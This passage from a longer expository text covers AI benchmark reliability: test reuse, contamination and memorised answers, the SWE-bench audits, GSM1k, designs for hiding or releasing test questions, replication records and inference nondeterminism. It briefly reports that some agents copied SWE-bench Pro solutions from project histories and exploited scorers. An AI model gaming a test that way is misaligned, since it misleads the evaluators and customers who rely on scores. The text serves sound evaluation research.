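The theory describes what could happen in the worst case. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) studied the actual effect of years of reuse in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* Researchers had been tuning their models on two famous image recognition tests, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for almost a decade. Recht and colleagues built new versions of both, with 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could.

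Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, far more than chance could explain. But the ranking hardly changed. The best model on the old ImageNet test came third on the new one, and the fourth-best came first.

If reuse had caused the fall, the newest models should have lost the most, since their designers had the most earlier scores to learn from. They tended to lose the least. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a much older method fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. Across all the models on CIFAR-10, the new accuracy was roughly

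1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7,

so each point gained on the old test was worth about 1.7 points on the new one. On ImageNet it was worth about 1.1.

Recht and colleagues think the new images were harder for the models. ImageNet's creators had asked paid workers to pick out the images that showed a given object, and an image that nearly every worker picks tends to be easy for a model. The researchers made three versions of the new test from the same pool of photographs, varying how often workers had to have picked an image for it to be included. Compared with the original test, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on one version, 3.2 lower on another and 2.1 higher on the third, although all three contained correctly labelled images. The researchers couldn't rule out that reuse had inflated every model's score by the same amount, because that would leave the ranking unchanged.

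The gaps between the three versions show that scores can easily differ by 6 points even when the writers carefully try to make the questions equally hard. A difference that size would account for all of Model M's fall from 85% to 79% in the earlier example.

Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, avoided the problem of harder questions by studying 120 contests on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. Kaggle usually splits each test set at random into two parts. Contestants see their scores on the public part during the contest, but learn their scores on the private part only at the end. Since the two parts should be equally hard, a public score higher than the private one suggests that the public part was overused.

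Roelofs and colleagues found very little overfitting. In the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the average gap between public and private scores was mostly within 2 points and as likely to be negative as positive. The most popular contest had 35,247 submissions. Gaps among the top tenth of submissions were typically less than 1 point, though somewhat larger than chance alone would produce. All five outliers had other problems. One hadn't split its data at random, three had a public or private part with about 200 examples or fewer, and one had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest using at least 10,000 examples, which is more than most language-model benchmarks have. They couldn't calculate error bars for the 86 contests with other scoring rules because Kaggle had released only total scores.

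Repeated use weakens test sets less in practice than in theory, perhaps partly because contestants are trying to build good models rather than extract the answers. Blum and Hardt suggested that people who use a test only to see whether a new model clearly beats the last one are in effect following the Ladder. Recht and colleagues add that the models people build may be too similar for much overfitting to occur. A test is still vulnerable to a vendor that sets out to exploit it.

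### Hardt on language models

Moritz Hardt, a co-author of the papers on Thresholdout, the Ladder and Kaggle, has since written a book on benchmarks. Quanta Magazine's October 2026 summary of Hardt's view was that benchmarks are "fundamentally broken" but can be fixed. In an earlier essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt argued that benchmarks worked in the ImageNet era because rankings carried over from one test to another, even though scores did not. By that standard, "Model M scores 85%" is a weaker claim than "Model M beats Model N".

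Hardt thinks language models have made rankings less reliable too. Leaderboards now often combine many tasks, and adding weak models can change which model comes first. Suppose a leaderboard averages each model's rank on three tasks, and Model M beats Model N on the first two but loses on the third. Model M leads with an average rank of 1.33, against Model N's 1.67. Now add two models that come last on the first two tasks but finish between Models N and M on the third. Model M's average rank becomes 2.0 and Model N's stays at 1.67, so Model N leads, though neither model has changed. Averaging scores instead of ranks avoids this, but gives more weight to tasks on which scores vary widely.

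Grading is also difficult because models are becoming better than the people who check their answers. Evaluators can use a language model as the judge and correct its bias with a few human-checked answers. But Hardt says that when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human-checked answers would.

The biggest change since the ImageNet era is in the training data. The contest rules then gave everyone the same training images, but each language-model vendor now chooses its own data, and some models have been trained far more than others on tasks like those in the test. Hardt compares this to a weaker student who may outscore a stronger one by cramming. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, note that benchmarks often rank models in contradictory ways,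 even when they are meant to measure similar skills. They propose fine-tuning every model on the same examples before the test, which they found brings the rankings into closer agreement.

Comparing models after extra training is sensible for a company that plans to fine-tune them anyway. It is less useful to a customer who will use Model M as sold, because the vendor's preparation for the test is part of the product that customer gets, provided it also helps with the customer's own questions. Outsiders can do the extra training only if the vendor lets them fine-tune Model M.

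## Publishing the questions or keeping them hidden

Outsiders can inspect a test and run it themselves only if they have the questions. But once the questions are on the internet, they tend to end up in the text that vendors use to train models, and a high score may then partly reflect memorised answers. Keeping the questions secret avoids this problem, but outsiders then have to trust whoever holds them. They couldn't tell if the holder had made mistakes in the questions, changed them between models, or shown them to a favoured vendor.

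### How questions leak, and what leaks do to scores

Contamination can happen without a vendor cheating, because vendors collect text and code from much of the public web, where copies of a popular test turn up in many places. Deleting exact copies helps, but *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussions and synthetic data can still expose a model to the answers.

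Test authors can put a canary string, a unique line of characters, in their files so that developers can filter them out. A model that can reproduce the string has probably seen a file containing it. But authors have to add the string before they publish, and somebody may copy the questions without it. Other ways of detecting contamination are unreliable or need training data that vendors seldom release. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, looked for traces of memorized items in models' internal activations. The only significant result (*p* = 0.0075) was no longer significant (*p* = 0.0745) once Braun allowed for the uncertainty in a correction, and the method found nothing even in models that other researchers had contaminated on purpose.

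Some models can reproduce published test questions that are not in their prompt. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four open-weight base models, which are trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. Each model got a few solved examples and a question from one of 20 benchmarks, and could keep writing after it had answered. An item counted as leaked only if the model then wrote it out in full, with its reference answer, and no part of it was in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 96.3% of the coding test HumanEval, including a misspelling of "example", and 80.1% of GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base wrote out 9.1% of HumanEval and 0.8% of GSM8K.

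The paper then marked every leaked item wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which took it from first place among the four models to last. This penalty is too harsh to serve as an estimate of ability, because a model may be able to solve a problem that it has also memorized. On GSM8K the adjustment cut ERNIE's score from 91.2% to 17.2%. But 17.2% of all the items is most of the 19.9% that hadn't leaked, so ERNIE solved

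17.2 / 19.9 ≈ 86%

of the unleaked problems, compared with about 92% of the leaked ones. If the two groups are equally hard, the leak added only about 5 points to the total. It could have added more, because ERNIE may also have trained on problems that it didn't happen to write out.

In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) measured the effect of exposure experimentally. Singh wrote 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four possible answers. The right answer depended on an arbitrary fact that no model could work out. Singh then fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on the facts for a different half of the tasks, so for every task one copy had seen the fact and the other hadn't. Across two models and two programming languages, the copies scored about 25% on tasks whose facts they hadn't seen, which is what guessing would give, and between 3.2 and 10.7 points higher on tasks whose facts they had seen.

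Rewording the tasks barely changed the average gain, which stayed at 6.3 points, while restructuring them reduced it to about 4. The size of these gains depends on how strongly Singh applied the fine-tuning, and a model can often work out the answers on a real test, so subtracting 6 points from a contaminated score would not reliably correct it. But the result suggests that paraphrasing an old test does little to refresh it.

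Hiding the grading rules from a model while it works doesn't help if the rules were in its training data. The instructions for one Terminal-Bench 4.0 task call for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach but give no vocal ranges. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that when Kimi K3.1 Pro was prompted to list those instructions, it included all four ranges that the grading tests check. An AI judge found that K3.1 Pro mentioned unstated rules while working on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the older Kimi K3. A capable model could guess some of these rules, since textbooks give standard vocal ranges, so this is weaker evidence of a leak than a copied misspelling would be.

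### SWE-bench Verified, August 2024 to February 2026

SWE-bench is the best-documented case of a public test going wrong. Each task gives a model a bug report or feature request from one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the project's code from before its developers fixed the bug or added the feature. The model changes the code, and the benchmark then runs tests, which the model isn't shown, to check that the change works and breaks nothing else.

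Many of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 of them, three to each task. OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three found a serious problem, which removed 68.3%, and chose 500 of the rest. GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one. OpenAI published the reviewers' labels for every task and warned that training data taken from the internet probably included some of the material.

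Vendors used SWE-bench Verified as a standard measure of coding ability for the next eighteen months. By February 2026, progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI examined whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations and published its findings in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

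Its engineers took the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and demanded details that the description didn't mention. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that uses another name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for extra features. One description covers a single bug in a mathematics library, but the tests also cover two others that the developers fixed at the same time.
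- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were hard for o3. That is about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500. If no model could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, only slightly above the 80.9% that the best model had reached. Because the audit started from failures, it was also unlikely to find tasks with tests lax enough to pass a wrong solution.

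OpenAI also checked for contamination by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 was given the details of each task and up to 15 turns. Each of the three models could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when the prompt contained only the task's identification number. OpenAI gave examples instead of a rate for each model, so its post shows that all three had been trained on some of the material but not how much this contributed to their scores.

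Faulty tests and contamination make each other worse. If a test requires a function name that the task description doesn't give, a model that works from the description will usually fail, but one that has memorized the original fix can pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly request. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that the parameter had appeared around version 4.1 of the software. Higher scores on tasks like this may reflect more memorization.

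### SWE-bench Pro and the July 2026 audit

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro instead. The public part of SWE-bench Pro has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. OpenAI had found less contamination in SWE-bench Pro than in Verified, and none of the models it tested could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

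OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after five months. Scores on the public part had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI audited that part too, estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and earlier attempts by models, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks for two separate reviews. In one, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision, classing 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of all 731). In the other, five experienced engineers examined each flagged task and classed 249 as broken (34.1% of all 731).

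Both reviews found descriptions that were misleading or left out requirements, narrow tests, and lax tests that an incomplete solution could pass. They differed most on the lax tests, which the engineers considered the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share of broken tasks could be higher.

The top score is hard to explain without some guessing or memory. A model that scores 80.3% has passed 587 of the 731 tasks. If 200 are broken, only 531 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Lax tests explain at most about 30 of these. On the other 26 or more, the model met a requirement that the description omitted or obscured. It might have inferred the requirement from the surrounding code, guessed it or remembered it. By the engineers' figures, there are at least 36 such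 tasks. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had mentioned signs of memorization in footnotes to their own SWE-bench Pro scores, but kept reporting the scores.

OpenAI and others found these faults because they could read the tasks, the tests and the original solutions. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, someone who had audited the whole set reported that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable and that the maintainers hadn't replied. When tasks are public, other evaluators can also remove those that don't work for them. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the benchmark "Flawed" and uses 484 of its 500 tasks.

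OpenAI did not release its labels for the individual SWE-bench Pro tasks, as Ganhotra points out, although it had released them for the original benchmark in 2024. Other researchers who have a model's saved results therefore have to repeat the audit before they can calculate its score on the sound tasks alone.

Agents sometimes find the answers to a test or exploit its scorer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some agents copied SWE-bench Pro solutions from the projects' saved histories. A fixed test therefore also needs a fixed, isolated environment.

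### GSM1k, a twin for a public test

Two years before the SWE-bench Pro audit, Scale AI tried to measure contamination by writing a new version of a public test and keeping it secret. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems modelled on GSM8K, the public set of grade-school arithmetic problems.

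People wrote all the problems, without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that took the same number of steps. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the researchers discarded any problem for which the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed this step and 1,375 passed a final quality check. The researchers then dropped another 170 so that the sizes of the answers matched GSM8K's.

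Zhang and colleagues checked in three ways whether the twin was as hard as the original. People asked to pick out the one new problem from a set with four GSM8K problems succeeded 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In a 15-minute test, 14 people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 new ones. Two old models whose training could not have been affected by GSM8K's publication, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, did about equally well on both sets.

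The newer models with the largest drops scored 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k. Chance alone can't explain that, since the difference between two scores of about 70% on sets of this size has a standard error of only about 1.9 points. A smaller gap means little for any single model, but nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families had one. The strongest models of the time, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had almost no gap. Even the models with large gaps could solve new problems. Phi-2 lost 6 points but got more than half of GSM1k right.

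Zhang and colleagues doubted that contamination fully explained the gaps. Models that assigned higher probability to the text of GSM8K, a rough sign of having seen it, tended to have larger gaps, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. The Llemma models' published training data included a few GSM8K problems, yet these models showed hardly any gap. Another model had one of the largest gaps, though it assigned the text relatively low probability. Its developers may have trained it on similar problems, or picked the version that did best on GSM8K.

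Later researchers have been cautious about the result too. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) treats it as a reason to suspect that the study's models had prior exposure, but says it doesn't rule out every other explanation. Braun notes that the comparison depends on how completely the two sets match. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found errors in about 5% of GSM8K, so a model's last few points on the original may depend on whether it has learned the wrong answers.

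*GSM-SEM* (2026) automated the idea by generating variants of existing problems that keep the same answers. Fourteen recent models did worse on variants of GSM-type tests than on the originals. Accuracy also fell by 5% on part of a reasoning benchmark from 2022, but not on a dataset from November 2025, as one would expect if the models had memorized the older tests. For coding, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated a comparison by Lo and Lo, who had changed the requirements or the starting code of 89 familiar tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%. These gaps are larger than GSM1k's, but the changes may also have made the tasks harder.

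The top model had reached 96.6% on GSM1k by the time Scale AI retired the leaderboard in January 2025, according to Scale AI's *Math* page. Zhang and colleagues had promised to release the problems under an open licence in June 2025, or sooner if three unrelated open models reached 95%. Scale AI now lists a *gsm1k* dataset on Hugging Face, so the release seems to have happened. However, the licence field in the dataset's information file is blank, and Braun treated the problems as material that others may not redistribute.

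### Four designs between public and secret

Test designers don't have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. This table shows what outsiders can still check under four compromises, with a fully public test for comparison:

| Design | Re-scoring | Re-running | Re-testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully public | Yes, if the vendor saves and shares the answers | Yes, while the model is available | Yes, if somebody writes new questions |
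| Public sample, hidden remainder | Sample only | Sample only | Yes, with new questions modelled on the sample |
| Regularly renewed questions | Yes, for published batches | Yes, for published batches | Yes, with each new batch |
| Neutral body | No, only the body can | No, only the body can | Only if outsiders know how the body collected its data |
| Hash now, release later | After release | After release, if the model is still available | Yes after release, with new questions modelled on the old ones |

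The holder of a test can publish a sample of its questions and hide the rest, as Scale AI did when it released 50 GSM1k problems while the leaderboard was running. A sample lets readers judge the quality of the questions. If 30% of a test's questions were broken, as in SWE-bench Pro, a random sample of 50 would almost certainly include some. If only 5% were broken, the sample would miss them all about 8% of the time. But the holder might publish its 50 best questions. To rule this out, it can publish a hash of every question and then use a public lottery to choose which ones to reveal.

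Readers can also compare a model's scores on the two parts, since a much higher score on the public part suggests contamination. With 50 public questions, this comparison is reliable only for large gaps, because a score of 85% has a standard error of 5 points.

LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, two benchmarks that Singh describes, keep adding recent questions. A model can't have trained on a question written after its training ended, although outsiders usually have to take the vendor's word for that date. The maintainers can publish each batch after using it, so people can inspect it and repeat the test.

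Replacing the questions makes scores hard to compare over time. Suppose Model M gets 85% on the January batch and Model N gets 83% on the June batch. The June batch may simply be harder, since careful attempts to copy a test's difficulty can still miss by several points, as the new ImageNet test sets showed. The maintainers therefore need to run Model M again on the June batch, which they can do only if its vendor still offers it. Writing new questions also costs money. Programs can produce endless variants by changing the numbers in a problem, but these cover a narrow range, and Singh's results suggest that a model can carry over what it learned from the original.

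A neutral body can run the tests, as the US standards institute NIST does in its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), launched in July 2026. Organizations with unpublished data supply a dataset and a task, developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three initial tests, all of which involve interpreting images: 641 trials on quantum devices, 10,000 on variations in the human genome and 3,000 on public-safety events.

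NIST posts the results of every system submitted, with the name of the submitting organization. This prevents a vendor from entering ten variants and showing only the best, as vendors could on Chatbot Arena. The leaderboard will include measures of uncertainty, according to the programme's road map (NIST, 2026). But the programme is voluntary and started with results from a single model. NIST's *FAQs* also warn readers not to expect similar performance on other data and tasks, so a good result on genome images would be weak evidence of Model M's ability in mathematics.

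Outsiders have to rely on NIST for the quality of the questions and the accuracy of the scoring. NIST doesn't sell models, so they have good reason to trust it more than a vendor that tests its own product, but it can still make mistakes. In 2024, OpenAI had three developers review every task for a benchmark, and at least 82 of the 500 tasks in the resulting benchmark were still faulty. A neutral body could reduce this risk by letting independent reviewers read the questions under a confidentiality agreement and publishing the share they found faulty.

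The holder can also delay release by keeping the questions secret and promising to publish them when it retires the test. GSM1k did this, with a deadline and a score that would trigger an earlier release. If the holder publishes a salted hash of each question and its answer on the first day, anyone can confirm after the release that it didn't swap questions or change the answer key between testing Model M and testing Model N.

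The holder should also publish a hash of each model's answers as soon as it has scored them. After the release, outsiders can then re-score Model M's original answers even if the vendor has withdrawn the model. None of these hashes can show whether somebody leaked the questions early. Zhang and colleagues worried about such a leak because they had to send GSM1k to vendors' computers to test closed models. They kept a few finished problems that they never sent to anyone, and would suspect a leak if a model did much better on the used problems than on the reserved ones.

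The main drawback of delayed release is that outsiders learn about faults late. If a test stays in use for eighteen months, as SWE-bench Verified did, customers could spend all that time choosing products by a score that depends partly on broken questions. A random public sample shortens the wait. Suppose an outside group writes 1,000 questions for Model M and its rivals, hashes them all and reveals 100 chosen by lottery. If readers find 30 faulty questions in the sample, they can report in the first week an estimate that between about 21% and 39% of the whole test is faulty.

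## The materials another team needs to repeat an evaluation

To repeat the evaluation of Model M, a team needs all 1,000 questions and the prompt, harness, sampling settings and grading rule that the vendor chose. If the team guesses one of those choices wrong, it may get a different score for reasons unrelated to the model.

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) describe a typical case in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*. They found two published SWE-bench Verified scores, about ten points apart, for nominally the same model. After an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code, they still didn't know which score to cite. The two teams had used different scaffolds (a scaffold is the part of a harness that gives an agent its tools and determines when it has to stop). The maintainers of the official scaffold had also moved its version label to different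 code in the meantime.

### What to keep, and what it is for

The table groups the replication materials by the first level of checking that requires them, either re-scoring the saved answers or re-running the test on the same model.

| Level | Material | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Re-scoring | Raw outputs (the model's full answers) | Nobody can grade the answers again |
| Re-scoring | Items and answer key, with version and hash | The checker may use a different edition of the test |
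| Re-scoring | Grader and its version | A new script or judge model may give a different score |
| Re-scoring | Score on each item | The checker can see that two totals differ, but not where |
| Re-scoring | Analysis code | The checker may average the scores differently |
| Re-running | Exact prompts, with any worked examples | Different wording can change the score by many points |
| Re-running | Harness code and its version | Hidden defaults may differ |
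| Re-running | Model snapshot and date of the run | The same name may now refer to another model |
| Re-running | Sampling settings | Answers may be more random, or stop too early |
| Re-running | Tools and limits | An agent with more steps or better tools solves more tasks |
| Re-running | Container image, for agent tasks | A software update may break a task or make it easier |
| Re-running | Cost in tokens, time and money | The checker can't plan a budget, or tell one attempt from a search over hundreds |

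Re-testing takes the same materials as re-running, with the question writers' instructions in place of the original questions.

A container image is a packaged copy of the operating system, programs and files that an agent works with. People usually refer to an image by a tag, such as "latest", but its owner can later attach the same tag to a different image. A digest, which is a hash of the image, always identifies the same one. A model name can also come to refer to a different model. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi point out that scores for "gpt-4o" in two papers reported six months apart may come from different models, which is why the date of the run belongs on the list.

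Besides the questions and the answer key, the raw outputs are the most important thing for a vendor to keep, because they remain useful after the vendor has withdrawn the model. If somebody discovers in 2028 that 20 answers in the key were wrong, the maintainers can correct Model M's score without running the model again. Storage costs almost nothing, since a thousand answers of at most 8,000 tokens each take up at most about 32 megabytes of plain text.

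The vendor should save the model's full answers. If it saves only the letter extracted from each multiple-choice answer, other teams can't tell whether the parser misread the answer. When Artificial Analysis loosened its parsing rule, Llama 4 Scout gained seven points, and anyone with the full answers could have calculated both scores. For coding tasks, the vendor should save the code the agent wrote, so that a checker can run it against corrected tests.

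### The 2023 dispute over MMLU

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models on Hugging Face, noticed that its MMLU score for Meta's LLaMA 65B was far below the one in Meta's paper. *Every Eval Ever* gives the scores as 48.8% on the leaderboard and 63.7% in the paper. In a discussion called *Why MMLU is so much lower than the results reported*, one user pointed out that Meta had mentioned custom prompts without publishing them. Another had reproduced the paper's score using HELM, Stanford's evaluation software.

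Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes how the company then ran three versions of the test on the same models. The questions were the same, with four options labelled A to D, but the programs had different rules for deciding which option a model had chosen:

- The original MMLU code compared the probabilities that the model gave to the four letters and took the highest.
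- HELM took the most probable next token (a word or part of a word), whatever it was, and counted the answer as wrong unless it was the correct letter.
- The leaderboard's software, the EleutherAI Harness, compared the probabilities of the four complete answers, including their text.

Suppose the correct answer is B, and the model gives 30% probability to "The", 20% to "B" and less to each of the other letters. The original code marks the answer right and HELM marks it wrong. With the Harness, the result also depends on the probability the model gives to the wording of each option. All three rules are defensible, and a reader who saw only "MMLU: 63.7%" couldn't tell which one Meta had used.

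Hugging Face published the commit, an identifier for one exact saved version of the code, for both the Harness and HELM, so others could run the same code. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), which retested the major models, went further by including every prompt and answer, so readers could re-score the results. It used the same five worked examples per subject for every model and the same prompts for all except Claude.

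To measure how much the prompt alone matters, the maintainers of the Harness later tested five models on the harder part of ARC, a set of school science questions, using two common prompt styles (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*). In one, the prompt contains only the question, and the harness checks which answer text the model gives the highest probability. In the other, the prompt lists the options with letters, and the model picks a letter.

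| Model | Question only | Lettered options |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0% | 26.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.5% | 42.8% |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2% | 25.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1% | 72.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.7% | 81.3% |

Mistral-7B leads Falcon-7B by 46 points when the prompt asks for the letter of an answer, and by 10 points when it doesn't. Falcon-7B scores barely above chance with the lettered prompt and 40% without it. The margins of error are less than 3 points. A vendor could therefore report a large lead that was mostly due to the prompt, by testing its own model with lettered options and copying a rival's score from a paper that didn't use them. Based on the scores they could match, Biderman and colleagues believe that the developers of Mistral and Llama used lettered options for their published ARC results without documenting it.

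The last step in calculating a score can matter as much as the prompt. MMLU covers 57 subjects, and Biderman and colleagues note that averaging over all the questions gives a score several points different from averaging the 57 subject scores. In an extreme example, a model that gets 810 of 900 algebra questions and 40 of 100 geometry questions right would score 85% over all the questions but 65% as the average of the two subjects. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, also depends on this last step. *Every Eval Ever* reports perplexities of 5.47 and 8.79 for Llama-2-7B on the same text. The total error was the same, but one program divided it by the number of tokens and the other by the number of words.

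### Why temperature zero doesn't fix the answers

A team with every item on the list may still get different answers. A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible token. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so the same question should produce the same answer every time, but in practice it often doesn't. *GYROval* (2026) quotes a warning in Anthropic's documentation that results at temperature zero "will not be fully deterministic".

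In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explained the main reason a model can answer the same prompt differently at temperature zero. The lab gave the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed in naming Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

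The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010.

A server handles questions from many users at once, in a batch. The size of the batch affects the order in which the software adds numbers, so the model's probabilities for the same question can differ very slightly between busy and quiet times. This usually has no effect on the answer. But if two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can decide which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that choice.

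Thinking Machines Lab showed that the operations a model normally uses to answer questions give exactly the same result each time they run on the same batch, but the user can't control the batch. The main problem is therefore not the unpredictable order in which parallel processors finish, which many engineers had blamed. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the random seed doesn't help, because a seed controls the random choice of tokens and not the arithmetic.

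The lab fixed this by rewriting three operations that add up long lists of numbers, so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch. All 1,000 answers about Feynman then came out the same. On a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, running on one graphics processor, the fix increased the time to produce 1,000 short answers from 26 seconds to 42. An earlier version of the fix had taken 55 seconds. A different processor or software version may still give different results, so the evaluator also has to record which ones were used.

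Other developers have taken up the idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding it to SGLang, a widely used program for running models. *LLM-42* (2026) proposes applying such guarantees only to requests that need them, such as evaluations and safety audits, so that ordinary users' requests avoid the overhead. *CoRun* (2026) uses padding to keep the shape of the calculation the same whatever else is in the batch. In its test, three models gave identical results on 32 prompts whether each prompt ran alone or in a batch of 32. The test also compared the exact probabilities of the chosen tokens, which would show a difference in rounding well before it changed a word. This matters because the answers were at most eight tokens long, and the Feynman answers didn't diverge until the 103rd token.

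These methods work for people who run the model themselves, or for vendors who choose to offer them. According to *GYROval*, hosted APIs do not currently guarantee determinism, which reduces server throughput by roughly a third when it is enforced.

A checker who uses an API therefore needs to know how large a difference to expect. Suppose that at temperature zero, 40 of Model M's 1,000 items are close calls that could go either way with equal probability, and the rest never change. The score then has a standard error of

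√(40 × 0.5 × 0.5) / 1,000 ≈ 0.3 points,

and two runs will agree within about 0.9 points 95% of the time. Eighty different essays about Feynman are compatible with a very stable score, because most of the differences in wording wouldn't change a grade.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites experiments by Atil and colleagues with much bigger swings, in which accuracy at temperature zero varied by double-digit percentages between runs. Close calls alone could hardly cause this on a long test. Even if every answer on a 1,000-item test were a coin toss, two runs would differ by more than 4.4 points only about 5% of the time. Swings of ten points suggest a short test, or a fault that affects many answers at once, such as a parser that fails when the format changes slightly.

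### Missing scripts, settings and costs

Benchmark developers often leave out the materials on the list. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) assessed 24 benchmarks against 46 good practices, with at least two reviewers for each benchmark. Three benchmarks had an easy-to-run script for repeating all the results in the original paper, four had a script for only some of the results, and 17 had none. The developers of 14 benchmarks reported neither repeated runs nor any measure of uncertainty.

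Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi scored the papers that introduced eight agent benchmarks and four older tests, including MMLU and GSM8K. They gave separate scores of 0, 0.5 or 1 for how fully each paper (or its public code) described the benchmark version, the harness, the model settings, the cost and the types of failure. The agent papers averaged 0.38 and the older ones 0.66. Among the agent papers, AgentBench scored highest at 0.70, while SWE-bench and GAIA each scored 0.20. None of the eight gave the cost of running the models or identified its container image by digest.

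One person did all the scoring in a single pass, and several decisions were close. Twelve papers are also too few to represent the field. The agent papers averaged 0.44 on describing their harness, and without that item their overall average would have fallen to 0.36. These figures don't support Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi's suggestion that agent papers score lower partly because they have to describe a harness, which the older tests didn't need. Missing costs and thin accounts of failures did more to lower the average.

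All the zeros came from omissions, and the audit found no false statements. The problem therefore looks fairly easy to fix, because software can record most of the missing details automatically. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi wrote additions of about 30 lines each for two agent harnesses, which make the harness save a file with the benchmark version, settings, cost and other details at the end of a run. Once a team has installed the addition, each further record takes almost no extra work.

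### A shared format for results

Saved details are still hard to use if every team arranges them differently. *Every Eval Ever* offers a common format, along with converters for logs from HELM, the EleutherAI Harness and the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, Inspect. Each record includes the model, the settings, the metric, whether the evaluator also developed the model, and how the evaluator accessed it, for example through a vendor's API. An optional second file covers individual test items, including an agent's tool calls.

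By May 2026 the project's public database held more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. The maintainers estimate that repeating those runs would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, not counting agent tasks and failed attempts. They keep conflicting results side by side, so a reader can find both scores for LLaMA 65B with the details that distinguish them. Nobody can edit an accepted record, but contributors can file a correction.

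The project accepts incomplete records because it would otherwise have to exclude most published results. With each of the 31 source formats counted equally, an average of 23% of records include the temperature and 27% name the platform that ran the model. Across all the results in the database, the platform is missing or marked "unknown" in 98%, because some of the largest sources don't report it.

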